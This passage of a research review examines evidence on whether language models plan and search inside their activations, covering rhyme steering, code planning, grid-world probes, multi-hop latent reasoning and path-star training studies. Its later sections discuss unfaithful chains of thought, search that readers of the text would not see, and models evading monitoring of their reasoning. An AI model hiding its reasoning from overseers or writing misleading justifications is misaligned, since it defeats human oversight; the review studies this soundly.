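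Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a prompt with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme 63% of the time in the best layer (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In the other 13 models, the rhyme changed in at most 7% of cases, even when they replaced the activations in every layer at once. Probes could read the rhyme at the line break in several of these models, but what the models wrote hardly depended on that information.

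Up to about layer 30 of Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activations on the last word of the first line changes the rhyme. After that, replacing the activations at the line break changes it instead. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the word to the line break. Patching only the path through these heads changed the rhyme 57% of the time, while patching through randomly chosen heads had no effect.

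### Why the rhyme studies disagree

Maar and colleagues reported planning in all 23 models they tested, a much more positive conclusion than Ma and Rui or Hanna and Ameisen reached. The models ranged from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and included Qwen3, Llama and two generations of Gemma.

They steered models using average differences in activations. To change an "-ing" rhyme to an "-ight" rhyme, they averaged the activations at one token over 85 first lines of each kind and added

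$$s = 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{ight}} - \bar h_{\text{ing}})$$

at that token. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, steering on the last word of the first line produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

Much of the disagreement comes from where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues' steering worked on the last word in every model, usually in early layers. But changing the activations for "wing" in an early layer is much like changing the word in the prompt. This would affect a model's output even if the model made no use of the rhyme until the final word and only then attended back to it. An effect at the line break is better evidence of a plan, because the rhyme isn't in the prompt at that position. Maar and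 colleagues found a strong effect there only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2, so the two studies agree on this point.

Maar and colleagues have separate evidence for backward planning. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in the missing word. Without the first line, the model could infer the right rhyme only from the wording of the second. All the models produced that rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme almost as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs.

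This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, who found little backward planning in Qwen-3. However, their test continued to steer the model toward the new rhyme while it filled in the last word. If the steering was strong enough to produce that rhyme after almost any line, it could have hidden a modest difference between two lines. Their method also missed some rhyme features. Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive, but a line can pass it because of its last few words, as when "bathed in a golden" makes "light" likely however the line began.

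The results are therefore consistent with each other if most of these models prepare for a rhyme only near the end of the line. Maar and colleagues' analysis of Gemma2 9B supports this. In four couplets, two attention heads accounted for most of the steering effect. They attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually contributed significantly only toward the end of the second line.

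Findings about how models choose between "a" and "an" differ because a model can have a mechanism for this choice without using it unprompted. When Maar and colleagues steered models toward answers such as "heart" in place of "eye", all 23 models used "an" less and "a" more. Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models never wrote "an" on their own. An added vector can activate a connection that the model seldom activates strongly enough by itself. Similarly, boosting made mid-sized Qwen-3 models write "an" where they had failed to do so.

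### Plans and improvisation in code

The carrot couplet also shows that two models can write similar lines in different ways. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave it to Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They call this improvisation, because features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before the model wrote the word.

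Under one test, a feature is part of a plan if it promotes a word that the model writes later, and if suppressing it removes that word and changes both the next token and something in between. On 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B could solve, the test classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left 36 unclassified.

In one problem, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Just before the model wrote a comma, a feature was promoting the "1" that came eight tokens later. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket without specifying how to sort. This is consistent with the model writing the comma because it planned to add the sorting instruction.

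Another example is less convincing. The model had to write a formula for tetrahedral numbers that includes the factor $n+2$, and Nainani and colleagues traced the plan for the "2" back to a feature at the word "find" in the instructions. Suppressing this feature made the model use a different, incorrect method. But the feature cannot have held a plan for that formula, because at "find" the model would not yet have read what it was supposed to find. Strong suppression can disrupt a model in ways that resemble the loss of a plan.

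The same problem provides one of the few signs of competing plans. The base model, before instruction tuning, had features promoting both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. It wrote the wrong formula, but as with "rabbit" and "habit", suppressing one option, here the minus sign, made it write the other. The base model solved all 11 improvised problems but only seven of the 13 planned ones. It still planned in many of the cases where it failed, so Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves planning but doesn't create it.

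### A language model in a grid world

The language-model experiment most similar to Sokoban is in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, received a text map of a grid, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and had to reach a goal square, choosing one move at a time. Its moves were always optimal on grids without obstacles, but only 67% were optimal on the most maze-like grids.

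The researchers trained probes to identify whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A small nonlinear network classified about 70% of squares correctly before the model began writing its reasoning, while a linear probe averaged 39%. The decoded maps usually placed the agent and goal within about two squares of their true positions, but showed walls poorly. Choosing between routes requires knowing where the walls are, so either the model had not yet worked out a route or the probe missed some of the information the model used.

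Depending on the grid size, 42% to 74% of the agent's wrong moves would have been correct on the decoded map. This could mean that the agent acted sensibly on a faulty map. But there are only four possible moves, and often more than one is optimal, so a fair number of wrong moves would be correct on the decoded map by chance.

A separate probe predicted the agent's next ten moves. It had to produce all ten at once, which prevented it from using its own earlier predictions to guess the later ones. Before any written reasoning, it predicted the first move correctly in 40% of runs and the first four in 13%. Random guessing would get four moves right 0.4% of the time. By about the eighth move, the probe almost never had the whole sequence right. (After the written reasoning, the first move was easier to read and longer sequences were harder.)

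Random guessing is a weak comparison because routes contain straight stretches. Suppose a probe could read only the first move, with 40% accuracy, and predicted the same move for the next three steps. If the agent continued straight on 70% of its moves, the probe would predict all four moves correctly in about 14% of runs ($0.4 \times 0.7^3$). The result for four moves could therefore come from information about the first move alone. A better comparison would be a probe trained on the text map without the model's activations, like the raw-board probes for Sokoban.

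The researchers also did not edit the decoded maps or plans. In a Sokoban-style test, they would have added a wall to the agent's internal map and checked whether the agent took a detour.

### Comparing the evidence

The planning horizons in the two kinds of study are only roughly comparable, because a Sokoban step and a token are different units. A 50-step Sokoban plan may consist of a few straight pushes, while eight tokens can be most of a line of verse. A rhyme also constrains only the last word, whereas a Sokoban plan specifies the whole route.

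The clearest difference is that the Sokoban network drops a blocked route by itself, whereas in the language-model studies researchers changed the plan from outside and observed different text. Hanna and Ameisen came closest to testing an obstacle when they forced models to continue after the wrong article or verb. When several animals remained but the forced verb was "is", the larger models tended to write "1", which fit the grammar but was the wrong number. The models may have revised their plan, or they may simply be more likely to write "1" after "is".

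| | Sokoban networks | Language models writing text | Language model in a grid world |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers decoded | The direction of the next push or step for each square | A rhyme, a coming noun or a later piece of code | A rough map and the next ten moves |
| Horizon | At least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead | Two tokens for articles and about eight for rhymes and some code | The first four moves in 13% of runs and almost never the first eight |
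| Success of interventions | Edits to box channels forced a different move 86% of the time | Replacing activations at the line break in every layer changed the rhyme 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% in 13 other models | Not tested |
| Evidence that the network compares alternatives | Two routes for one box suppress each other through identified weights | Two candidate words were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and two code tokens in Gemma-2-2B, but no comparison step is known | Not tested |
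| Evidence of revision | Negative values from walls erase blocked routes, and editing those values usually prevents this in the long-term channels | Some models changed the planned word after a forced article or verb, but this may only reflect grammar | Not tested within the activations |

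## Whether reasoning models search in their activations or in their written reasoning

The Sokoban network can search only in its activations. A reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, can also search in its written reasoning. It can write down a candidate, work out where it leads, write that it fails, and go back to try something else. If frontier models do most of their searching this way, findings about search in the activations of puzzle networks may not apply to most of it.

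A model can also split a search between its activations and its written reasoning. When it writes "try going down instead", its forward pass has picked that option over others it could have written. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* that a model trained to predict the text of a search has to learn all the components of the search, including any that the text leaves out. A written search through three candidates could therefore depend on an unwritten selection from many more, or just on a habit of trying obvious things first. How much of the search can go unwritten depends on what the model can do before it writes anything.

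### Picking the best item on a list

Alex Mallen tested this on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, OpenAI models now several generations old. Each problem is a short list of candidates, such as A: (0, [2, 3, 1]), B: (2, [1, 2, 3]) and C: (1, [3, 1, 2]). The first number is the position of the digit to read, counting from zero, so the candidates are worth 2, 3 and 1, and the answer is B, the highest. The prompt supplies the candidates, but the model has to evaluate each one and select the best.

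GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo both did best when they could explain their reasoning before answering. When they had to answer with a single letter, GPT-3.5-turbo failed, and GPT-4-turbo had some success only if the instructions came before the list. That order let it work out each candidate's value as it read the list. When the instructions came at the end, it had to do everything in the last few tokens, and it failed too.

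This last failure is hard to interpret. GPT-4-turbo did almost as badly at reading off the value of a single pair when the instructions came last, so it may have been unable to evaluate the candidates, which it would need to do before comparing them. Mallen ran and wrote up the experiment in a day, with little prompt tuning.

He also gave a more general argument, which he credits to Fabien Roger. To evaluate ten candidates in parallel at a single token position, a model needs ten copies of the evaluating circuit in its weights, because one copy can't process ten different inputs at once. Training would have to build all ten, so a model is unlikely to learn this kind of search.

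The argument is much weaker when the candidates have their own token positions, since a transformer applies the same weights at every position. The chess network Leela has 64 positions, one for each square, and the graph-searching transformers extended the reachable set of every point at once. A language model with a long prompt has thousands of positions. The argument therefore applies to search within a single position, not to search in activations generally.

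### Mazes and Sokoban with the search written out

In *Beyond A**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of search more directly. They trained transformers of 15 million to 175 million parameters from scratch to find shortest paths through mazes. Some models learned from the maze and its solution alone. Others also saw a written record of the A* algorithm's search, listing each square it considered, the length of the path to it and the estimated distance remaining. These models had to write out their own search before giving the route.

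The models that wrote out their searches did better than those trained on solutions alone, even though the searches ran to thousands of tokens. With 100,000 training examples or fewer, the solution-only models got much worse, and even the smallest model with written search beat much larger ones without it.

Xiang and colleagues found that on small mazes, the model that gave the route directly did about as well as the smaller models that searched in writing, but it fell further behind as the mazes grew. They conclude that models can internalize the reasoning for simple problems, but that this becomes harder as problems become more complex.

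That is a plausible reading, but the two groups of models were also trained on different data. One group was trained on every decision A* made, while the other was trained only on the finished route and had to learn a method without being shown one. The models without written search may have had enough layers to solve larger mazes but failed to learn how, as happened with the graph-searching transformers. The results show that written search is easier to learn, but not that search in the activations is impossible.

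Lehnert and colleagues also trained a transformer on Sokoban. It searches in text, and it found an optimal solution to 93.7% of unseen puzzles. Other networks search for Sokoban solutions in their activations, so the game itself evidently doesn't determine where the search happens.

Their transformer also used up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A* program it had learned from. They had the model write several searches for each training puzzle, then trained it on those that were shorter than the original and still ended in an optimal plan. Some of the missing steps may have been unnecessary, but the model may also have learned to rule out some bad options without writing them down. If developers reward a language model for shorter reasoning, part of its search could move into its activations in the same way, and people reading the text wouldn't see it.

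### Does the model know the answer in advance?

If a reasoning model plans its solution before writing it, its early activations should contain information about where the reasoning will end up. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for this information on 12 tasks in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* They studied Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on the tasks with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem.

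Their probe takes the activations $H$ at one token and one layer, passes them through a small trained network, and then uses the language model's own output matrix $L$ to make a prediction:

$$P = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{GeLU}(HA)\,B\,L\big).$$

Only $A$ and $B$ are trained, and GeLU is a simple nonlinear function. Xu and colleagues trained such probes to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the length of the reasoning.

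In the parity task, the model must say whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. It goes through the digits one by one in its written reasoning. With one digit left to count, the probe's probability for the right answer was still 0.51 in both models, where guessing gives 0.5. Once the model had counted the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97 in the GRPO-trained model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. The cycle task asks whether two points lie on the same loop of connections. The probe could read the answer there only once the written reasoning had traced a complete path or loop.

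On multiple-choice questions about common sense and general knowledge, however, the probe could often predict the answer within the first few tokens. For the next two tokens, the probes for upcoming text had the right token among their top five predictions more than half the time, and they usually did worse further ahead. Reasoning length was predictable for parity, but only because longer sequences take longer to count.

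Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have a "myopic" planning horizon. The evidence is good on parity and cycle, because the models also scored close to chance on those tasks when they had to answer without written reasoning, which supports the probe evidence that the answer wasn't available early.

But neither task involves much search. Counting digits requires no choice between alternatives, and each point on a loop leads to only one other point. A model could compare several possible next steps before each sentence it writes without encoding the final answer, and this kind of probe would miss those comparisons.

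### Why a failed probe shows little

A probe detects only the information its designers train it to detect, and only if the network encodes that information in a form the probe can decode. If Bush and colleagues had probed the Sokoban network only for a timed list of moves, they might have missed its map of future moves and concluded that it had no long plan.

On almost all of Xu and colleagues' tasks, the model was more accurate when it had to answer immediately than the probe was when predicting the answer from the first tokens of the model's reasoning. They take this as a sign that the early signal is a rough impression rather than a worked-out plan. It also means that the probe misses some of what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. The model may compute its best immediate answer only when it has to give one, or the information may be spread over several tokens while the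 probe reads one at a time.

A failed probe would be stronger evidence against planning in a model's activations if the same probe had succeeded on a similar model known to plan. Without that check, researchers can learn more by removing the written reasoning and testing what the model can still do.

### How far models get without writing

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) provides the clearest test of planning. It uses star-shaped graphs, with several equally long branches leading out from a center. The prompt lists the connections and names the point at the end of one branch, and the model must immediately name the first point on that branch. The branches look alike from the center, so the model has no shortcut for finding the right one.

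Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained each model on branches of one length, with only the right answer as feedback. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to handle three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, which are at least thousands of times larger, learned to handle five. The researchers couldn't train GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, but with its reasoning turned off it handled five steps, or seven when the prompt included solved examples. The test was lenient, since a model passed at a given length if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of branches. But with written backtracking, models learned to solve 20-step graphs in only 20 training updates.

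The limit arises partly because training fails to find search methods that the models could carry out. Models trained on five-step graphs could solve some with up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six to eight steps did no better than guessing. The transformers in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* solved problems with many more steps after training on a mixture of short and long ones. Real training data is also a mixture, so *The Depth Ceiling* probably goes too far when it says that current models "fundamentally require" written reasoning for complex tasks. Still, GPT-5.4 was trained on such a mixture and reached only seven steps.

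Even these steps may not be search. In the small transformer, attention concentrated on the path leading back from the end point to the center. A model that works backward along this single path doesn't have to compare the branches.

### Chains of facts

Most other measurements use multi-hop questions, in which the model needs one fact to look up the next. For example, to name the element whose atomic number is Nikola Tesla's age at death, a model has to recall that he died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon.

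A model can answer a multi-step question correctly without working through the steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" so often that it gets the answer without working out the year. They therefore left out questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training.

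*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) avoided the problem by training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Both results call for caution because facts added late in training seem to behave differently from facts learned in pretraining.

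Newer models are much better at combining real facts. Greenblatt designed the questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* to make shortcuts and lucky guesses rare. The arithmetic scores in the table come from *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025), which tested expressions with five to seven operations.

| Model, answering immediately | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions | Arithmetic |
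|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% | 68.3% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. The Gemini figures are a little uncertain because nobody can fully turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt marked any response that included reasoning as wrong, which could make the scores too low. The scores could also be too high if the model sometimes used reasoning that the service didn't return.

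### Better recall or longer chains?

These improvements could come from knowing more facts, recalling them more reliably or carrying out more steps in a row. Recall clearly matters, since Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52% when Greenblatt used better-known facts. In another test, he put tables of all the relevant facts into the prompt, so the model only had to look up one entry after another. With the problem repeated several times, Claude Opus 4.5 then answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones, so it had enough layers to chain four lookups when it didn't have to recall the facts.

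But unreliable recall can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy falls too fast as hops are added. If each hop succeeded independently with the same probability, Gemini's 60% on two hops would imply about 77% per hop, which predicts 46% on three hops and 36% on four. It scored 34% on three and close to chance on four. This calculation is rough, since the hops aren't equally difficult. Perhaps each fact takes several layers to recall, and the model runs out of layers.

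A related comparison suggests the same thing. Opus 4.5 correctly added two recalled numbers, such as a composer's age at death and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote, 85.7% of the time. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, it was right only 7.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. A model can recall the two numbers in parallel, but it can't look up the element until it has added them.

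Models can also benefit from text that adds no information. Greenblatt added filler tokens after the question, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, and Gemini's three-hop score rose from 18% to 34%. Filler raised Opus 4.5's score on 907 fairly easy competition math problems from 45% to 51%, and the type of filler (counting, dots or dummy Latin text) made almost no difference. Repeating the problem five times worked equally well. Earlier studies had found no such benefit in models released before 2024.

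Filler tokens add positions where the same weights can run, though they don't add serial depth. A model would need those extra positions to avoid the duplicated circuits in Mallen's argument. But nobody has shown that models use them to evaluate alternatives, and Greenblatt notes that the mathematics results would look the same if filler helped only with arithmetic.

Solving a problem immediately doesn't require comparing candidates either. For example, Opus 4.5 immediately solved a problem about how many ways the police could handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. Finding the answer, $7 \times 5 \times 3 \times 1 = 105$, takes only a formula and a short multiplication, so there is no reason to assume the model ran through the arrangements.

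So far, the trend is toward better recall and more parallel computation, along with somewhat longer chains. This is weak evidence for hidden search, because almost none of these tests requires search, but it shows that the room for hidden search is growing. The models in the table are no longer the newest, and a looped model could have more serial depth than any of them.

### When the text is not the real reasoning

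All this assumes that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Reasoning that doesn't is called unfaithful. A model might choose an answer in its activations and then write a justification that includes alternatives it never seriously considered. The text would look like search, even though any search had happened in the activations.

This is most plausible on problems that the model can solve without written reasoning. Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever their probe gave a confident answer within the first five tokens. The model skipped reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions, and average accuracy over all 12 tasks barely changed. Long written reasoning on questions like these is therefore poor evidence that the model deliberated.

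A model can't solve a 20-step graph or a long parity problem without writing out its reasoning, so some of the computation must happen in the text. *The Depth Ceiling* cites a 2025 study in which Emmons and colleagues found that models struggle to evade monitoring of their reasoning when they need that reasoning for the task. The benefit of written reasoning doesn't appear to come mainly from its length. On the competition problems, filler raised Opus 4.5's score by six points, while real reasoning raised it by 45.

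Even when a model needs written reasoning to solve a problem, that reasoning may be incomplete. A long problem forces the model to write down intermediate results, but not the options it rejected at each step. A short decision may not require any writing. Choosing whether to admit a mistake, for example, could take fewer steps than the seven GPT-5.4 managed on the star graphs. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet, its features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, but a reader of the finished couplet would have seen only one of those words.

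## Training objective and training data

A Sokoban network that pushes a box into a corner can no longer get the reward for finishing the level. During a language model's pretraining, a wrong prediction doesn't affect the text the model sees next, because teacher forcing supplies the correct token after every prediction.

Outcome reinforcement learning is closer to the Sokoban training, since the model has to continue from its own text and gets no reward if an early error makes the final answer wrong. But it gives less guidance than the Sokoban rewards, which also rewarded partial progress.

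### The first step on a five-armed star

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed the path-star task to show how teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to plan. The task uses the same kind of star-shaped graph as *The Depth Ceiling*, but the model has to write the whole path from the center to the end of one arm. The small example below has five arms, all starting from point 7.

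| Arm | Points from the center outward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 12, 31, 4 |
| 2 | 7, 25, 9, 18 |
| 3 | 7, 3, 40, 22 |
| 4 | 7, 16, 27, 11 |
| 5 | 7, 38, 5, 14 |

The model receives the 15 connections in random order, along with the center (7) and the goal (22). The correct output is 7, 3, 40, 22. Only the step from 7 to 3 requires a choice, and the easiest way to make it is to work backward from 22 to 40 and then to 3.

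During training, the model sees the correct 3 before predicting 40, and the correct 40 before predicting 22. For both predictions, it only has to look up the connection that starts at the previous point. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing more from the later steps, so it can learn to use the goal only from the first step.

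The first step is hard to learn on its own because it depends on a chain of lookups that must all be right. Suppose the chain has three stages and the model could learn any of ten operations at each. Only one of the 1,000 combinations works, and the others do no better than guessing, so the model can't improve gradually through small changes to its weights. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) argues that learning this step is at least as hard as learning parity (whether a list of bits has an odd or even number of ones). Parity is very hard for neural networks to learn from answers alone.

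Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which uses a recurrent memory instead of attention. The models fit up to 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did about as well as picking an arm at random, which is right 20% of the time with five arms. When given a random first step, most of the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

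Writing the path backward largely solved the problem, because each point has only one predecessor. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the correct path during training, so that the model had to predict every point from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, where the model learned the points nearest the goal first. On most graphs, the model could not fit even the training data.

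They conjectured, but did not test, that the same problem affects story writing, where an author may need to choose a backstory before writing the conflict it will resolve.

### Easier versions of the same problem

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) showed that ordinary transformers can learn the path-star task after small changes to the training. One change replaced some points in the correct path with random ones, so that the model could not rely on the previous point. Other changes left that shortcut available, such as letting the goal be any point on an arm or varying the length of the arms from one example to the next.

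Frydenlund argues that these changes help because they give the model easier versions of the same problem. If the goal is sometimes 3 or 40 instead of 22, the model can learn to trace back zero steps or one step before it has to trace back two, whereas the original task always requires the full chain. This also explains why the transformers in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, which trained on graphs with many different distances, learned to search despite teacher forcing.

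None of Frydenlund's methods worked reliably on larger stars, and success depended on details of the set-up. With the original data format, the random-goal method succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs. In another experiment, models had to match the first point of each arm to its last before writing the path. Matching required no choice between arms, yet the models learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty is in tracing an arm, not in planning. The path-star failure is therefore better evidence that long chains of lookups are hard to learn than that next-token prediction prevents models from comparing options.

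Ordinary text contains both easy and hard problems, so a model trained on it should be less prone to this failure than one trained on identical star graphs. But neither study measured how much training on ordinary text helps a model learn to plan.

### Predicting further ahead

Another fix is to train the model to predict several upcoming tokens at once. In the example, a model at point 7 would have to predict both 3 and 40. It can find 40 by looking one step back from the goal, then find 3 by looking one step back from 40. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* that a simplified two-layer transformer learns this backward method on a small star with two arms. In their experiments on somewhat longer arms, training to predict two tokens ahead gave 100% accuracy, while next-token training stayed at 50%.

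Next-token training did make progress on a tree that branches at every step, where the Clever Hans cheat does not work, but predicting several tokens still usually worked better. On logic puzzles that require finding values that satisfy many conditions at once, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% when the model predicted seven tokens ahead. On Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, it rose only from 60% to 65%.

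Results on five-armed star graphs are mixed. Huang and colleagues found the same backward pattern of attention in a larger transformer trained on them. But in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models that predicted four tokens ahead failed when the five arms had length five. A model trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear solved the same graphs. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports nearly 100% accuracy on every star tested for a model also trained to predict its own next internal state. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) changes the data instead, inserting future subgoals into the training text.

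DeepSeek trained its V3 model with a form of multi-token prediction, so results about pure next-token prediction do not apply directly to every large model.

### When the model has memorized the graph

Next-token training can also succeed on very large star graphs if the model learns the graph in advance. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models on every connection in a single star with up to 50,000 points, and on the first steps toward 75% of the arm ends (*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*). The models could then predict the first step toward the remaining ends, in some cases with 100% accuracy.

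The models represented points on the same arm as close together, so a model could choose its first step by picking the neighbor of the center whose representation was closest to the goal's, without tracing the arm. This works like a learned estimate of distance, so it is more like a heuristic than look-ahead.

Language models also store much of their knowledge in their weights. They might use it to make good long-range choices about familiar subjects, yet do poorly on a new graph given in the prompt. Success on familiar planning problems is therefore weak evidence that a model is searching.

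### Do a model's own mistakes create pressure to plan?

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing reduces the pressure to plan for ordinary words too. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" and the model can continue as if it had been right. A model that trains on its own outputs has to continue from its mistaken "a". They hypothesize that such models, including those trained with reinforcement learning, face more pressure to plan, but did not test this.

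The idea is plausible where an early choice affects the reward. A reward for correct mathematics might not affect how a model chooses articles such as "a" and "an". Having to continue from its own choices also doesn't make the first step on a star graph easy for a model to learn. An outcome reward depends only on whether the model chose the right arm, while teacher forcing supplies the correct first step. With either kind of training, a model that has to answer immediately must still discover the same chain of lookups.

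Reinforcement learning has a clearer advantage when the model can write before answering, because the model can then trace the path backward in text, one easy lookup at a time. This fits the results in *The Depth Ceiling*, where written backtracking let models solve star graphs with much longer arms. The reward can therefore encourage planning that takes place mostly in the text.

### Outcome rewards need easy examples

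*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies how a reward for the final answer can teach a model to write useful intermediate steps. The task has two separate chains of $n$ points. The model sees all the connections and a starting point, and has to name the last point on the chain that contains the starting point. It can write other points first. The attempt ends when the model writes either chain's last point, and it earns a reward only if that point is the right one.

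If the conjecture behind the TC0 limit holds, no transformer of fixed depth can answer immediately for chains of every length. One layer is enough if the model writes out its steps. The model can follow the chain directly, but it can also earn nearly the full reward by wandering back and forth, as long as it rarely leaves the right chain. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training leads their one-layer transformer to the direct method if a fixed share of the examples start near the end of the chain. The training time grows only polynomially with $n$, and the trained model can follow the chain from any starting point.

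If every training example starts far from the end, learning becomes infeasible. Even after a training time exponential in $n$, the model's behavior has barely changed.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model steps forward with probability $p$ and otherwise jumps somewhere at random, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. From $m$ steps away, its chance of success is

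$$p^m + \frac{1-p^m}{2}.$$

If $p$ improves from 0.90 to 0.91, success from three steps away rises from 86.5% to 87.7%, but success from 100 steps away rises by less than 0.003 percentage points. Training on easy examples therefore reinforces small improvements that the model can then use on hard ones.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model, on systems of arithmetic equations. They rewarded correct final answers in the required format and tested the model on problems at difficulty level 15.

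| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training on easier problems worked much better than training on problems of the test difficulty, even when the model never saw a problem above level 10. Easy problems still helped in a separate test that kept the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems fixed. Training on only very easy problems did not work.

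On problems with a single chain of dependent variables, a language model grader judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions first traced the chain backward and then computed the values forward. This written procedure is efficient but involves little search. The two-chain task also has only one way forward from each point.

The Sokoban rewards may have helped in a similar way to easy examples, since a network that could not yet finish a level could still earn a point by pushing one box onto a target.

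### Learning when to turn back

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden-tree task that requires exploration. An agent starts at the root of a tree it can't see and looks for a goal at the end of one branch. At each point, it can go down one of $k$ branches or back up, and a label shows whether it is at a branching point, a dead end or the goal. The agent earns a reward only for reaching the goal, and the attempt ends if it repeats a move from the same point.

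Yang and colleagues showed that two attention heads are enough for depth-first search, which explores one branch fully before turning to the next. One head finds the branches the agent has already tried from its current point and lowers their scores. The other reads the label and favors moving up at a dead end and down elsewhere.

Suppose a branching point has three branches. The label head adds 2 to the score of each branch and subtracts 6 from the score for going up. The memory head subtracts a total of 60, shared equally among the branches already tried. After one branch fails, it scores $2 - 60 = -58$, while the other two still score 2, so the agent tries one of them. After all three fail, each scores $2 - 20 = -18$. Going up now has the highest score, $-6$, so the agent turns back.

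Reinforcement learning can provably produce this mechanism without any examples of search. The agent first trains on trees one level deep, where it learns to leave dead ends and avoid repeating moves. It still tends not to go back up after exhausting a lower branching point, so on deeper trees it succeeds mainly when it guesses the upper branches correctly. In a four-level tree with three branches at each branching point, that happens about one time in 27. Training on two-level trees fixes this, and the agent can then search much deeper trees.

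When some branches are more likely to contain the goal, the best policy depends on whether the reward shrinks with time. If reaching the goal at step $h$ earns a reward of $\gamma^{h-1}$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, the best policy tries the most likely branches first. In simulations with three branches, training produced this order. Sokoban's small penalty per step similarly favors shorter solutions.

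The agent searches by going down each branch to test it. The Sokoban network often can't do this, because it can't undo a bad push. The theorem is therefore more relevant to language models that explore websites or write and test code than to latent planning.

### Exploration helps, but alternatives disappear

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning on a fixed graph. The model first learned from random walks between some pairs of points. The paper proved that imitation can at best teach the model to reproduce how often each next step appeared in the data for a given current point and target. If a combination of current point and target never appeared, the model's choice could be anything.

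With a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise, basic reinforcement learning is equivalent to training the model to imitate its own correct paths. Its advantage over imitating the original data is that the model can find paths missing from that data. In experiments with a one-layer transformer, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on new pairs of points, while further training to imitate the original data reduced it.

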